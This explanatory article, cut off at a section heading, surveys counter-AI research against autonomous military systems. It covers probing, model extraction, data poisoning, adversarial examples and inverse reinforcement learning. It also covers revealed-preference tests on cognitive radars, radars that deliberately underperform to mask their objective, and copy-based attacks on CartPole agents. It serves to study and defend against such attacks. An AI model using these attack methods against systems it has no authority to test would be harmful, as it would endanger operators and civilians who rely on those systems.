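# Counter-AI: how adversaries study and degrade the decision models of autonomous systems, and what this does to trust in civilian sensors

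## What counter-AI is and what it attacks

Counter-AI is the effort to degrade an opponent's artificial intelligence or to find and exploit its weaknesses. The term comes from military writing, but much of the research behind it comes from computer security, where researchers call it adversarial machine learning. Its targets range from programs that label photographs to software that steers uncrewed vehicles. An invented encounter at sea, simpler than any real one, illustrates the vehicle case.

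An uncrewed boat holds a post at the mouth of a strait. An opponent's patrol drone flies towards it from different directions and at different heights, and records what the boat does each time. After dozens of passes, the recordings show that when the drone comes in low from the east, the boat turns away to the west and needs about ten minutes to return. When the drone comes in high, the boat stays put. A week later the drone makes six low passes from the east, each beginning before the boat has returned to its post. The boat ends up well out of position, and another vessel goes through the gap.

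The boat is an autonomous system, meaning a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a human directing each one. Its radar and cameras produce raw data, *x*. A perception model, *f*, which is a learned part of the software, turns the data into a description such as "small aircraft, closing". A policy, or decision model, π, maps that description to an action, *a*, which here is a course and a speed. The whole process can be written as *a* = π(*f*(*x*)). The drone's owners know a good deal about *x*, because they created part of the situation, and they can see *a*. They never see *f*(*x*), so they cannot tell from one pass whether the boat classified the drone as a weapon or gives way to anything that flies low.

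Engineers can write a policy by hand, as a list of rules, or have a program learn one through reinforcement learning. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes this method as exploring a problem while an evaluation function scores the system's behaviour. The boat would run many practice patrols in a simulator, steering more or less at random at first, and receive a score (the reward) that rises while it keeps its post and falls when it hits something. Training adjusts the policy so that moves which led to high scores become more frequent. This can take a lot of practice. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. Nobody writes the rule "turn west when something comes in low from the east", and the boat's makers may not know that it has this habit. Training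 may have produced the habit because it scored well in a simulator where no opponent flew the same approach six times in a row.

Flying the drone at the boat to see what it does is probing, which means deliberately creating situations to see how an opponent's system responds. People also do this to each other without AI. In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a combatant recalls making a fake radio call at Pokrovsk in Ukraine in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench whose status his side did not know. Russian forces were listening and sent two soldiers to check the trench. A drone overhead filmed them coming out of a bunker, which settled who held the position. He proposes that similar effects are possible with automated classifiers but says he has not observed any. With enough recordings, a prober might attempt model extraction, which means building a working copy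 of a model from its observed inputs and outputs. The prober could then rehearse against the copy instead of the boat.

### Attack, defence and the neighbouring trades

Writers use "counter-AI" both for attacking an adversary's AI and for protecting one's own. A writer in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, argues that Australia's future lies less in building the best AI than in breaking the adversary's. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a briefing from the US Army Cyber Institute, uses the term for protecting and assessing American systems, and calls the attacks "adversarial AI". A former head of digital transformation at the CIA, writing in The Cipher Brief, wants one strategy to cover both. The two are hard to separate in practice because testing one's own model means attacking it. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is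 just another thing to deceive* (2025) makes this point about Chinese software that companies sell as protection for AI models, since the same tools give users practice in attacking an opponent's.

An opponent could also get rid of the boat by breaking into its computer and changing the code, jamming its radio link, or sinking it. In the encounter above, the computer runs the code its makers installed, the radio works and the hull is sound. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to ordinary cybersecurity.

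Some writers define counter-AI more broadly. According to Defense One, Chinese military writers divide the target into data, algorithms and computing power, and count physical strikes on data centres as attacks on computing power. Atlantic Council analysts list the theft of model weights (the numbers that training produces) alongside poisoned datasets, blinded sensors, severed data relays and damaged hardware. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* also argues that military AI brings no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, only graver consequences. The broad definition suits a planner who wants to destroy an autonomous boat by any means. It is too broad for studying whether one side can learn how another's machine decides, because it includes attacks such as missile strikes, which work just as well on a boat with no AI. Some operations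 combine hacking with counter-AI, as when a thief copies a model's weights and then studies them to learn how the model decides.

### Four points of attack

Attackers can corrupt the data used to train or update a model, which is called data poisoning. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a hypothetical model that recognises enemy armoured vehicles, whose builders must first collect a large number of images. An opponent who could slip mislabelled images of lorries into that collection would damage the model before it was deployed.

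Once the model is in service, the attacker can alter what reaches its sensors. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model produce the wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues cite a well-known case in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, causing a classifier to misclassify them.

The patrol drone attacks the boat through their shared environment, by where it flies. It is not disguised and sends the boat no false data, so the boat's perception may be accurate and better cameras would not help. If the drone's owners trained its flying by trial and reward against the boat or a copy of it, the result would be an adversarial policy. This is a way of behaving, developed against a particular opponent model, that uses ordinary moves to make that model fail.

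The remaining point of attack is the alarms and recommendations that the system gives its operator, and how the operator interprets them. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes decoys that set off so many false alarms that they overwhelm human reviewers, who eventually have to ignore the AI. The study left this option for later work and examined only attempts to hide objects. Too much trust is also a weakness. Feldman and colleagues name trust in the system as a contributing factor when Patriot missiles in Iraq struck their own side.

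### What the attacker knows

How well these attacks work depends on what the attacker can find out about the model. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the parameters that training produced. An attacker who knows all four has "white-box" access and can calculate directly which small change to an input will do the most harm. Researchers study this case mainly because it is the worst one for the defender.

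An attacker with query access, usually called "black-box" access, can submit inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. Bastian says an attacker can get this access by capturing a sealed device with the model aboard or by finding a remote service that answers repeated requests. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who can only observe from outside has even less information. In this case, which Bastian calls the "hidden box", the attacker works from assumptions about the model's training or behaviour, for instance by predicting a force's surveillance tactics and guessing at the AI behind them.

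The patrol drone falls between the last two. It chooses part of the boat's input, as a querying attacker does, but it sees only the boat's movements and has no control over the waves, the other traffic or the boat's orders. Each pass also uses fuel and may alert somebody ashore, so a thousand passes over a guarded strait are much harder to make than a thousand queries to a web service. However, Biggio and Roli point out that even a "zero knowledge" attacker knows something. Anyone who knows what a classifier is for knows roughly what data went into it, and anyone can see that the boat is there to guard a strait.

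Zhang and colleagues ran a deliberately small experiment to measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the target. They trained a simple neural network that sorted images from a standard research collection with 73 percent accuracy, then attacked it five times with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge reduced accuracy to 8 percent. One who had neither the training data nor the right network design, and so built a stand-in and attacked that, reduced it to 18 percent. When the researchers blurred the stand-in's training pictures to mimic an opponent with different sensors, accuracy fell to 20 percent. They call the weakest case "black-box", but their attacker sends no queries, so it is closer to Bastian's hidden box.

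Those attacks worked because of transfer, the tendency of an attack developed on one model to work on another. Bastian reports a comparable result for face recognition, using a stand-in that differed from the target in both structure and training data. But he also warns that, for a system that monitors propaganda, a hidden-box setting may make a stand-in hard to build. Both experiments fed altered digital images to perception models, so neither bears directly on a policy that an opponent has only watched from a distance.

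### Origins

Zhang and colleagues consider electronic warfare in the Second World War the nearest precedent for counter-AI. Both sides rapidly developed radio and radar devices and ways to defeat the enemy's. The advantage went to whichever side was fastest to notice that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and field another. Spammers and the developers of email filters went through the same cycle. Spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for and added innocent ones, and in 2005 they began to hide the text inside pictures. Research papers on fooling learned spam filters date from 2004, which is why Biggio and Roli object to histories of the subject that start with modern neural networks.

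Those histories begin with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example". The researchers took an image *x*, a classifier *f* and a wrong label *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. In one set of photographs that a network had labelled correctly, such changes made it label every one an ostrich.

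The changes also partly carried over to networks that had not been used to make them. In a test on handwritten digits, a smaller network misread 20.3 percent of images altered to defeat a larger one, but made no errors on images with stronger random noise. The larger network misread only 6.6 percent of images altered to defeat the smaller one. This partial transfer accounts for much of the military interest in counter-AI, because it suggests that an attacker might prepare an attack on a model without having access to it.

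The term had reached American defence research by 2019, when a study cited by Bastian used "Counter-AI" in its title. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* reports that at a special-operations conference around the same time, the Pentagon technologist Mike Kramer described the aim as "attacking the autonomy, not just the platform". The article adds, without offering evidence, that an adversary who sees enough of an AI's inputs and outputs can deduce the algorithm that connects them. Chinese commentary summarised by Defense One urges planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions and to manoeuvre in ways that disrupt the patterns those algorithms learned, which is nearly the same plan as the patrol drone's.

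### The claim, link by link

Statements like these add up to a larger claim, which has four links:

1. An outsider can learn a decision model by watching and provoking it.
2. What the outsider learns is enough to make the model fail.
3. This works outside the laboratory.
4. The contest lowers trust in sensors that civilians rely on.

Evidence for one link does not establish the next. A copy of the boat's policy might predict its ordinary patrols very well but fail in exactly the unusual situations that an attacker needs. An attacker might also find the low eastern approach by trial and error, without copying the policy.

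The sources disagree about whether attacks work outside the laboratory. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief insists that they are "not theoretical". Zhang and colleagues found that attacks designed to hide objects are difficult to prepare and deploy in real operations, and that cheaper and more effective methods that use no adversarial technique are often available. One case that Vassilev and colleagues cite fits both views, because the attackers fooled a commercial model but gave no sign of having studied it first. Investigators identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had made them by cropping, masking and blurring.

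The link to civilian trust differs because it concerns people. Civilian sensor networks are shared systems that civilians use to learn where things are or what is happening. They include AIS and ADS-B, the radio systems that ships and aircraft, respectively, use to broadcast their identity and position. Both commonly get the position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS. An attacker can jam GNSS signals by drowning them out, or spoof them by sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real.

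Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains how attacks on military AI could also affect civilians. Armed forces have reason to use commercial and open data in their AI systems, so an opponent who corrupts that data to fool a targeting system also corrupts it for its civilian users. The article also describes a near miss that involved no attack. The US military almost boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system that drew on open data and signals intelligence led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

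False positions can mislead a ship's officer whether or not anyone meant them for a learned model, so harm to civilian networks is not by itself evidence that someone has learned and exploited an opponent's policy. Trust, the belief that a source is dependable, also differs from reliance, which is acting on what the source reports. An officer who no longer trusts the positions on the screen may still steer by them at night because nothing better is available, so a count of ships using the system would not show the loss of trust.

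## Theory of inferring a decision rule from behaviour

By now the drone's owners have a long record of approaches and turns, and they want to know what the boat will do next. They might be able to infer the boat's policy from this record, and perhaps also the goal behind it, meaning the reward that shaped the policy in training. The policy is enough to predict the boat in situations like those on record. The goal would be more useful, because anyone who knows it, and knows how the boat moves, can work out what the boat should do in situations that nobody has seen yet. In theory, however, the prospects for inferring the goal are much worse than for predicting actions.

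### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning learns a policy from a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that observed behaviour is optimal under some reward and tries to find that reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal.

Suppose the boat always turns west when the drone comes in low from the east, although it could hold its post. Each choice brings some reward at once and some later, and the boat picks the larger total. These invented numbers all explain the turn:

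| Possible goal | Turn (now + later) | Hold (now + later) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid damage: turning wastes fuel now but keeps the boat safe later | −2 + 6 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Turn |
| Keep away from aircraft: the turn itself earns the reward | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Turn |
| No goal: every action earns nothing | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Either |

More identical passes won't separate these goals, because both predict the same behaviour, but a change of circumstances might. If the patrol is in its last hour and the later reward has only an even chance of arriving, turning is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to the boat that avoids damage, so it holds its post. The boat that simply keeps away from aircraft still turns.

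When the number of situations is finite, there is an exact description of the rewards that fit. Let *R* list the reward in each situation. Let *P*<sub>π</sub> hold the chances of moving from each situation to each other one under the observed policy, and *P*<sub>a</sub> the same chances if the boat takes action *a* instead. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount applied to reward that arrives one step later. Then *R* fits the policy exactly when, for every action *a*,

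(*P*<sub>π</sub> − *P*<sub>a</sub>)(*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* ≥ 0.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and (*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* is the total discounted reward that the boat can expect from each situation if it keeps to its policy. The inequality means that no departure from the policy leads, on average, to a situation with a higher expected total. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that these are linear constraints on *R*. They still hold if every reward is doubled or set to zero. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes the zero reward as "trivial" and notes that there are other trivial rewards.

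More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that even perfect knowledge of the optimal policy leaves the reward undetermined. The observer would also need the value function, which the policy does not directly reveal. This function gives the total future reward that the system expects from each situation. The paper also shows that when the optimal policy includes some randomness, an observer who sees the same reward at work under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover it up to a constant. The end-of-patrol case above works in the same way. So the drone's owners need to vary the boat's circumstances as well as the drone's approach. But the result assumes that the observer knows the whole policy in each environment, and the owners have only a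 few dozen passes in one strait.

An observer can still predict the boat's behaviour despite this ambiguity. The rewards in the table imply different reasons for the boat's turn, but under either of the first two it will turn the next time the drone comes in low from the east. An observer can also copy the policy directly without inferring a goal, though only experiment can show how well this works. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng took a middle course. They assumed that an expert, such as a driver, maximises a weighted sum of known features, and used this assumption to give an algorithm for learning the demonstrated task. The drone's owners cannot safely extend a prediction from circumstances they have recorded to ones they have not.

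### A test for radars that adapt to their targets

Some radars are easier to study than the boat, because they repeatedly divide a limited resource among their targets. A cognitive radar adjusts its waveform, its beam and the time it spends on each target according to what it has learned. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a target can find out, by manoeuvring and listening, if such a radar is maximising some objective. The method comes from revealed preference theory, which economists use to test whether any consistent set of preferences could explain what a shopper bought at various prices. Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes there is a reward to find, whereas this method first tests whether there is one. It also lets the observer set the equivalent of the prices by manoeuvring.

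In one version, a single owner flies several drones that an enemy radar is tracking. In each period *k*, the owner chooses the drones' manoeuvres, which determine how precisely the radar can already predict each drone's position. This precision is higher for a drone that flies steadily than for one that jerks about. The precisions form a list, α<sub>k</sub>, and play the role that prices play in a shopper's budget. Detectors on the drones measure how much beam time each receives, which gives a second list, β<sub>k</sub>. The sum of each drone's precision times its beam time cannot exceed the radar's fixed budget. The hypothesis is that the radar picks the β within this budget that maximises a utility *U*(β), that *U* is the same in every period, and that more time on any drone always raises it.

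Afriat's theorem, from 1967, turns this hypothesis into arithmetic. A suitable *U* exists exactly when one can find numbers φ<sub>k</sub> and positive numbers λ<sub>k</sub> such that, for every pair of periods *k* and *s*,

φ<sub>s</sub> − φ<sub>k</sub> ≤ λ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>·(β<sub>s</sub> − β<sub>k</sub>).

Here φ<sub>k</sub> is the utility of the choice in period *k*, and λ<sub>k</sub> converts budget into utility. If β<sub>s</sub> was within the radar's budget in period *k*, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so β<sub>s</sub> cannot rank above the radar's choice. *N* periods give about *N*² such inequalities in 2*N* unknowns, and a standard linear-programming routine can check whether they have a solution.

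An invented example with two drones and two periods shows how a radar's choices can fail the inequalities. Drone A has a price of 1 and drone B a price of 2 in period 1, and the prices swap in period 2. The budget is 10 in each period. The radar gives A 2 units of time and B 4 in period 1, then A 4 and B 2 in period 2, so each choice costs 10. At period 1 prices, the later choice would have cost only 8, so the radar passed over an option that was within budget. It did the same with the earlier choice in period 2, so it has ranked each choice above the other. The inequalities become φ<sub>2</sub> − φ<sub>1</sub> ≤ −2λ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>1</sub> − φ<sub>2</sub> ≤ −2λ<sub>2</sub>, which add up to 0 ≤ −2(λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>), and no positive λs can satisfy this.

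If the radar instead gives A 4 units and B 3 in period 1, then A 3 and B 4 in period 2, each choice costs 10 in its own period and would have cost 11 in the other. The radar therefore never rejected one allocation in favour of the other. Setting the φs equal to each other and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, so the radar passes.

Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. A radar that split its budget at random, with every split equally likely, would fail this two-period test only if it spent less than a third on A in period 1 and less than a third on B in period 2. That happens one time in nine, so a radar with no objective would pass eight times in nine. Even a long record that passes shows only that the radar behaves as if it were maximising something. Krishnamurthy (2025) stresses in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*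 that the result is a set of possible utilities, and that a single best estimate is not useful because any utility that ranks the options in the same order fits equally well.

The prober can still use the set to make predictions. Suppose that in period 3 both prices are 1 and the budget is 7, so that each of the passing radar's two earlier choices would cost exactly 7. If the radar now gave A more than 4 units, it would be choosing an allocation that cost less in period 1 than the 4 and 3 it chose then. If it gave A less than 3, it would contradict its choice in period 2. The prober can therefore predict that a consistent radar will give A between 3 and 4 of the 7 units, even without knowing the radar's preferences.

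Measurement error can make a consistent radar seem to fail the test. The prober therefore finds the smallest relaxation of the inequalities that lets the record pass, and compares it with the relaxation that measurement error alone would require. A prober who knows the statistics of the errors can then cap the chance of wrongly rejecting a real maximiser at, say, 5 percent. The chance of the opposite mistake, accepting a radar that is not a maximiser, depends on the prober's manoeuvres. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a procedure that adjusts the manoeuvres step by step to make this mistake less likely, though it may settle on manoeuvres that are better than similar ones but not the best overall.

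This probably carries over only partly to the boat. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) calls inverse reinforcement learning "a trivial case" of revealed preference, which seems too strong. The radar test treats each period as a separate choice under a known budget, but the boat's turn matters because of what follows over the next ten minutes, and outsiders don't know what limits its makers set. The test is also weaker when the opponent is itself playing a game. Krishnamurthy extends it to groups of radars or drones that coordinate, but warns that for games in general the conditions may always hold, in which case no record of behaviour could fail the test.

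### Behaving slightly worse to hide the objective

The radar's designers can make its objective harder to infer. In *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021) proposed a radar that deliberately makes slightly worse choices, so that its true objective only just passes the test. They developed the idea further in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022).

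Masking reduces the slack that the radar's true utility leaves in the inequalities. A utility with a lot of slack is a confident guess for the prober, while one with almost none is at the edge of the set of candidates. The designers choose a masking level η between 0 and 1. The radar then computes the responses that lose the least utility while reducing the slack to at most (1 − η) times its original value. At η = 0 the radar behaves normally, and at η = 1 no slack is left.

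In the two-drone example, the radar could remove all the slack by giving each drone 3⅓ units in both periods. That comes to 10 at either set of prices, and the prober learns only that the radar did not react. But the radar is then no longer adapting, which is what it was built to do. In the calculation by Pattanayak and colleagues for a prober with noisy measurements, the radar's response also becomes constant as the weight on concealment grows without limit.

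In simulations with 50 periods, the loss in utility rose steadily with η, the degree of masking, and its size depended heavily on the objective. A utility built from squares required about a tenth as much departure from normal behaviour as one built from square roots. Pattanayak and colleagues conclude that small sacrifices confuse the prober considerably. However, these sacrifices are measured in units of the model's own utility, so they cannot be used to work out how many aircraft a real radar would lose track of.

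A companion paper, *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers a prober who already knows the radar's objective, such as a strong signal relative to interference, and is trying to find the radar's resource limits. The radar hides these limits by deliberately exceeding them slightly. The evidence is again a simulation, and all of this work comes from one group of researchers and their collaborators.

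Both schemes assume that the prober does not know about the masking. A prober who suspected it might look first at the objectives near the edge of the set, because that is where a masked radar places its own objective. Pattanayak and colleagues leave this case to future work. For now, the theory supports only the conclusion that a defender who knows which test the prober uses can make that test less informative, at some loss of performance.

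### How many probes a noisy opponent costs

Randomness is a cruder defence, and its effect is easier to calculate. Suppose the drone's owners know that the boat turns when a drone comes within a certain distance, and that this distance is equally likely to be any multiple of 100 metres from 100 to 800. On each pass, they fly the drone to a chosen distance and see whether the boat turns.

If the boat is consistent, three passes are enough. Suppose the true distance is 300 metres. The drone flies to 450 metres and the boat stays put, which leaves 100 to 400. At 250 metres the boat turns, which leaves 300 and 400. At 350 metres it stays put, so the answer is 300. Each pass halves the list, so eight possibilities take log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 passes. In information theory terms, identifying the distance takes 3 bits of information, and each pass provides one.

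Now let the boat give the wrong response with probability *p*, independently on each pass. The uncertainty that this adds to one answer is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. Noise now takes up *H*(*p*) of that, so each answer gives at most 1 − *H*(*p*) bits about the turning distance, a limit called the channel capacity. Identifying the distance with near certainty therefore takes roughly 3 / (1 − *H*(*p*)) passes or more.

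| Wrong responses | *H*(*p*) | Information per pass (bits) | Limit on passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 percent | 0.469 | 0.531 | about 6 |
| 30 percent | 0.881 | 0.119 | about 25 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

The percentages are shares of responses that are wrong. A boat that decides by coin toss on 10 percent of passes is wrong on only 5 percent, because the coin is right half the time, and the limit is then about 4. If it decides by coin toss on 30 percent of passes, the limit is about 8.

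These are idealised limits, and a real prober would do worse. The obvious method is to repeat each of the three questions and take the majority answer. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, asking each question three times takes nine passes and still gives the wrong distance about 8 percent of the time. If 30 percent are wrong, asking each question nine times takes 27 passes and gives the wrong distance about 27 percent of the time. A better questioning method would bring the prober closer to the limits, but no finite number of noisy answers can make the result certain.

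This protection makes the boat less reliable in every encounter. At 30 percent, it does the wrong thing in nearly one case out of three, whether the visitor is a probing drone or a fishing boat on a collision course. At 50 percent, the prober learns nothing because the rule no longer affects what the boat does. A sensible designer would randomise where two actions are almost equally good, but not where a mistake could sink a vessel. This gives the prober a reason to concentrate on dangerous situations, where the boat has to be predictable.

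### Using a model without becoming predictable

Once the drone's owners have a model of the boat, they want to act on it. Suppose the strait has three channels, north, middle and south. The boat can guard one at a time, and a vessel gets through if it picks an unguarded channel. If each side picks each channel with equal probability, the vessel gets through two times in three on average, and neither side can do better by changing its plan alone. Game theorists call this pair of plans a Nash equilibrium.

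From the record, the boat appears to guard the north channel 60 percent of the time, the middle 35 percent and the south 5 percent. The best response to a model is the plan that scores highest if the model is right. Here that plan is to always go south, which would succeed 95 percent of the time. It is also the easiest plan to defeat, because a boat that detects the habit, or never had the supposed weakness, can wait in the south channel and stop every vessel.

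| Vessel's plan | Success if the model is right | Success if the boat knows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel equally often | 67% | 67% |
| Middle and south equally often | 80% | 50% |
| Always south | 95% | 0% |

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed finding the compromise in the middle row with a restricted Nash response. The exploiter assumes that the opponent follows the model with some probability *w* and is otherwise free to play as well as it can, and solves the game under that assumption. In the strait, a *w* below about 0.56 gives the cautious plan, and one above about 0.77 gives the reckless one. In between, the best plan is to avoid the north channel and split the traffic between the other two. *w* expresses how far the exploiter trusts the model, and it has to be chosen outside the method.

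Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set a stricter standard. Over a series of encounters, the exploiter must never expect less in total than equilibrium play would have guaranteed. It may risk only what the opponent has already given away through real mistakes, which the paper calls gifts. The boat's preference for the north channel is not a gift, because a vessel that picks channels at random gets through two times in three whatever the boat prefers. But suppose the boat once leaves to refuel, so all three channels are open. A vessel choosing at random is then certain to get through, which is a third of a success more than the guarantee. On the next crossing the owners can risk that third by choosing south two times in three and middle otherwise. This plan succeeds one time in three at worst, and 85 percent of the time if the model is right.

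The guarantee concerns averages over many crossings. It would be little comfort to someone with a single vessel to send.

### When the behaviour is bait

An opponent that knows it is being watched can also adopt a habit to mislead the observer. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on Multiagent Learning*, called this the "get taught and exploited" problem: the opponent behaves in a way that teaches the learner a certain response, then exploits it. The boat's owners could leave the south channel open for a month while the drone records the pattern, and be waiting there when the vessel comes. Feldman and colleagues describe the same thing in unarmed combat, where fighters spend the opening phase assessing each other and trying to mislead each other.

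More observation does not solve this, since a patient opponent can supply as much false evidence as the learner collects. A habit is better evidence the more the opponent would give up by faking it. If only a camera drone flies past, the boat's owners lose almost nothing by leaving the south channel open for a month. If real cargo passed through on some of those days, the owners would lose much more by faking the habit, which would make it better evidence. The learner is therefore easiest to deceive when it uses harmless probes, which are also the cheapest.

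Limiting the damage is more practical than trying to detect the trick. If the habit was bait, the compromise plan still gets half the vessels through (right-hand column of the table above).

### What the theorems assume

Every result so far assumes that the opponent's policy stays fixed. Afriat's inequalities use one utility for the whole record, so if engineers retrain a radar halfway through, the record can fail even though each half would have passed. Krishnamurthy describes measures of how nearly a record passes, such as the largest share of it that is consistent, but finding that share is computationally hard for long records. He also gives a method for tracking an objective that changes over time, but the observer must see noisy versions of the gradients that the opponent uses as it learns, and it is hard to see how a drone overhead would get those.

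The theorems also require the prober to know what the opponent is responding to. In the beam test, both sides know the statistical model of how the drones move and how accurately the radar measures them. But the boat may be reacting to its fuel level, to a ship behind the drone or to an order from shore. Two passes that look identical from the air then draw different responses, and the prober mistakes a regular rule for a noisy one. The problem is worse if the hidden input stays constant during the probing and changes on the day of the attack. Feldman and colleagues describe such an arrangement in Aegis, a warship combat system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior crew prepares several packages of automated behaviour, which the captain can activate as needed. Someone who has studied one package in peacetime may know very little about another.

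Finally, the prober needs enough encounters. Finding the turning distance took three passes because the drone's owners already knew that the rule was a distance and that only eight were possible. If the boat's decision to turn depended in some arbitrary way on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as daylight or nearby traffic, the prober would have to test all 1,024 combinations, even if the boat were perfectly consistent. UCSB's *Learning Vulnerabilities using Deception, Targeted Search, and Innovative Experimentation* describes a university project that aims to predict and disrupt adversarial AI from limited or incomplete data, using game-theoretic models and a simulation testbed, but it gives no figures for how much data is enough. Real policies usually produce similar actions in similar situations, so a prober can skip most of the combinations. However, the prober has to guess where this regularity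 holds, and may skip a combination that would reveal a strange habit left over from training, the kind an attacker would most like to find.

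## Experiments in copying a policy by watching it

To copy a policy directly, an observer records pairs of situation and action, then trains a model to take the same action in the same situation. Roboticists call this imitation learning and use it to teach machines from human demonstrations. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, treats the pairs as ordinary training examples. When the copy acts on its own, a small error takes it into a situation that the original never entered. The record has no example for that situation, so further errors become more likely.

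*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) contrasts behaviour cloning with DAgger, which trains the copy on what the original would do in situations the copy itself reaches. DAgger requires querying the original, which the drone's owners could do only by staging each situation at sea.

### Attacking a pole-balancing program through a copy

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tested whether a copy based on a short record of the target's behavior is good enough to attack the original. They trained their targets with DQN, A2C and PPO2 to play CartPole, a simulation in which a cart keeps a pole upright by moving left or right. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, and each step with the pole up earns one point. DQN estimates how many points each action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest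 estimate. A2C and PPO2 adjust the policy directly and use such estimates as a guide.

The attacker begins by recording 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of the target's play, including the rewards. The shortest record is equivalent to only two full episodes. The attacker then trains a copy by deep Q-learning from demonstrations. The copy learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the total future reward it expects from action *a* in situation *s*. One part of its training penalty is

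max<sub>a</sub> [*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *l*(*a*)] − *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>E</sub>),

where *a*<sub>E</sub> is the action that the target took, and *l*(*a*) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. The penalty disappears only when the copy rates the target's action at least 0.8 above every alternative. Other parts of the penalty keep *Q* consistent with the recorded rewards. The copy then continues to practise in the attacker's own replica of the environment.

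Finally, the attacker trains a second program. At each step, this program either leaves the target's observation alone or alters it to make the target take the action with the lowest *Q* in the copy. The program loses a point for each alteration, and at the end of the episode it gains every point that the target failed to score.

In a separate experiment, Behzadan and Hsu tested whether attacks designed on the copy transfer to the target. They calculated small changes to the observations that would make the copy switch actions, applied the same changes to the target's observations, and counted how often the target switched too. The table gives averages per episode for both experiments.

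| Target | Steps watched | Points lost, out of 500 | Observations altered | Successful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 490.7 | 7.1 | 175.1 |
| DQN | 2,500 | 488.1 | 8.1 | 78.2 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 486.4 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 490.9 | 8.5 | 156.4 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 487.6 | 8.7 | 151.5 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 487.2 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| PPO2 | 5,000 | 490.2 | 8.7 | 173.9 |
| PPO2 | 2,500 | 487.2 | 7.8 | 113.0 |
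| PPO2 | 1,000 | 477.6 | 7.3 | 74.7 |

The points lost, which Behzadan and Hsu call regret, hardly depend on how long the attacker watched. A loss of about 478 to 491 points means the pole fell after roughly 9 to 22 steps. The attacker altered only about 6 to 11 observations per episode, but the episodes were so short that this was between a third and more than nine-tenths of what the target saw. DQN was the only target for which the number of altered observations rose steadily as the attacker's watching time fell.

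Transfer depended much more on the length of the record. For the DQN target, successful transfers fell from 175 to 78 to 3.3 per 500-step episode, or from about 35 percent of steps to less than 1 percent.

The results likely differed because the two experiments required different things of the copy. The first assumed that every alteration produced the action the attacker wanted, so the copy only had to show which action was worst at each moment. In pole balancing, the worst action is probably much the same for any competent policy, and the copy could have learned it from practice in the replica. Behzadan and Hsu do not report a test of an attacker that had not watched the target, so their results do not show how much the watching contributed. For transfer, the copy also had to match the target in fine detail, because the same tiny change in the numbers had to alter the decisions of both.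 A rough copy of the boat's policy might show the drone's owners when a turn to the west would do most harm, but it might not show them how to cause that turn.

### Scoring as well and behaving alike

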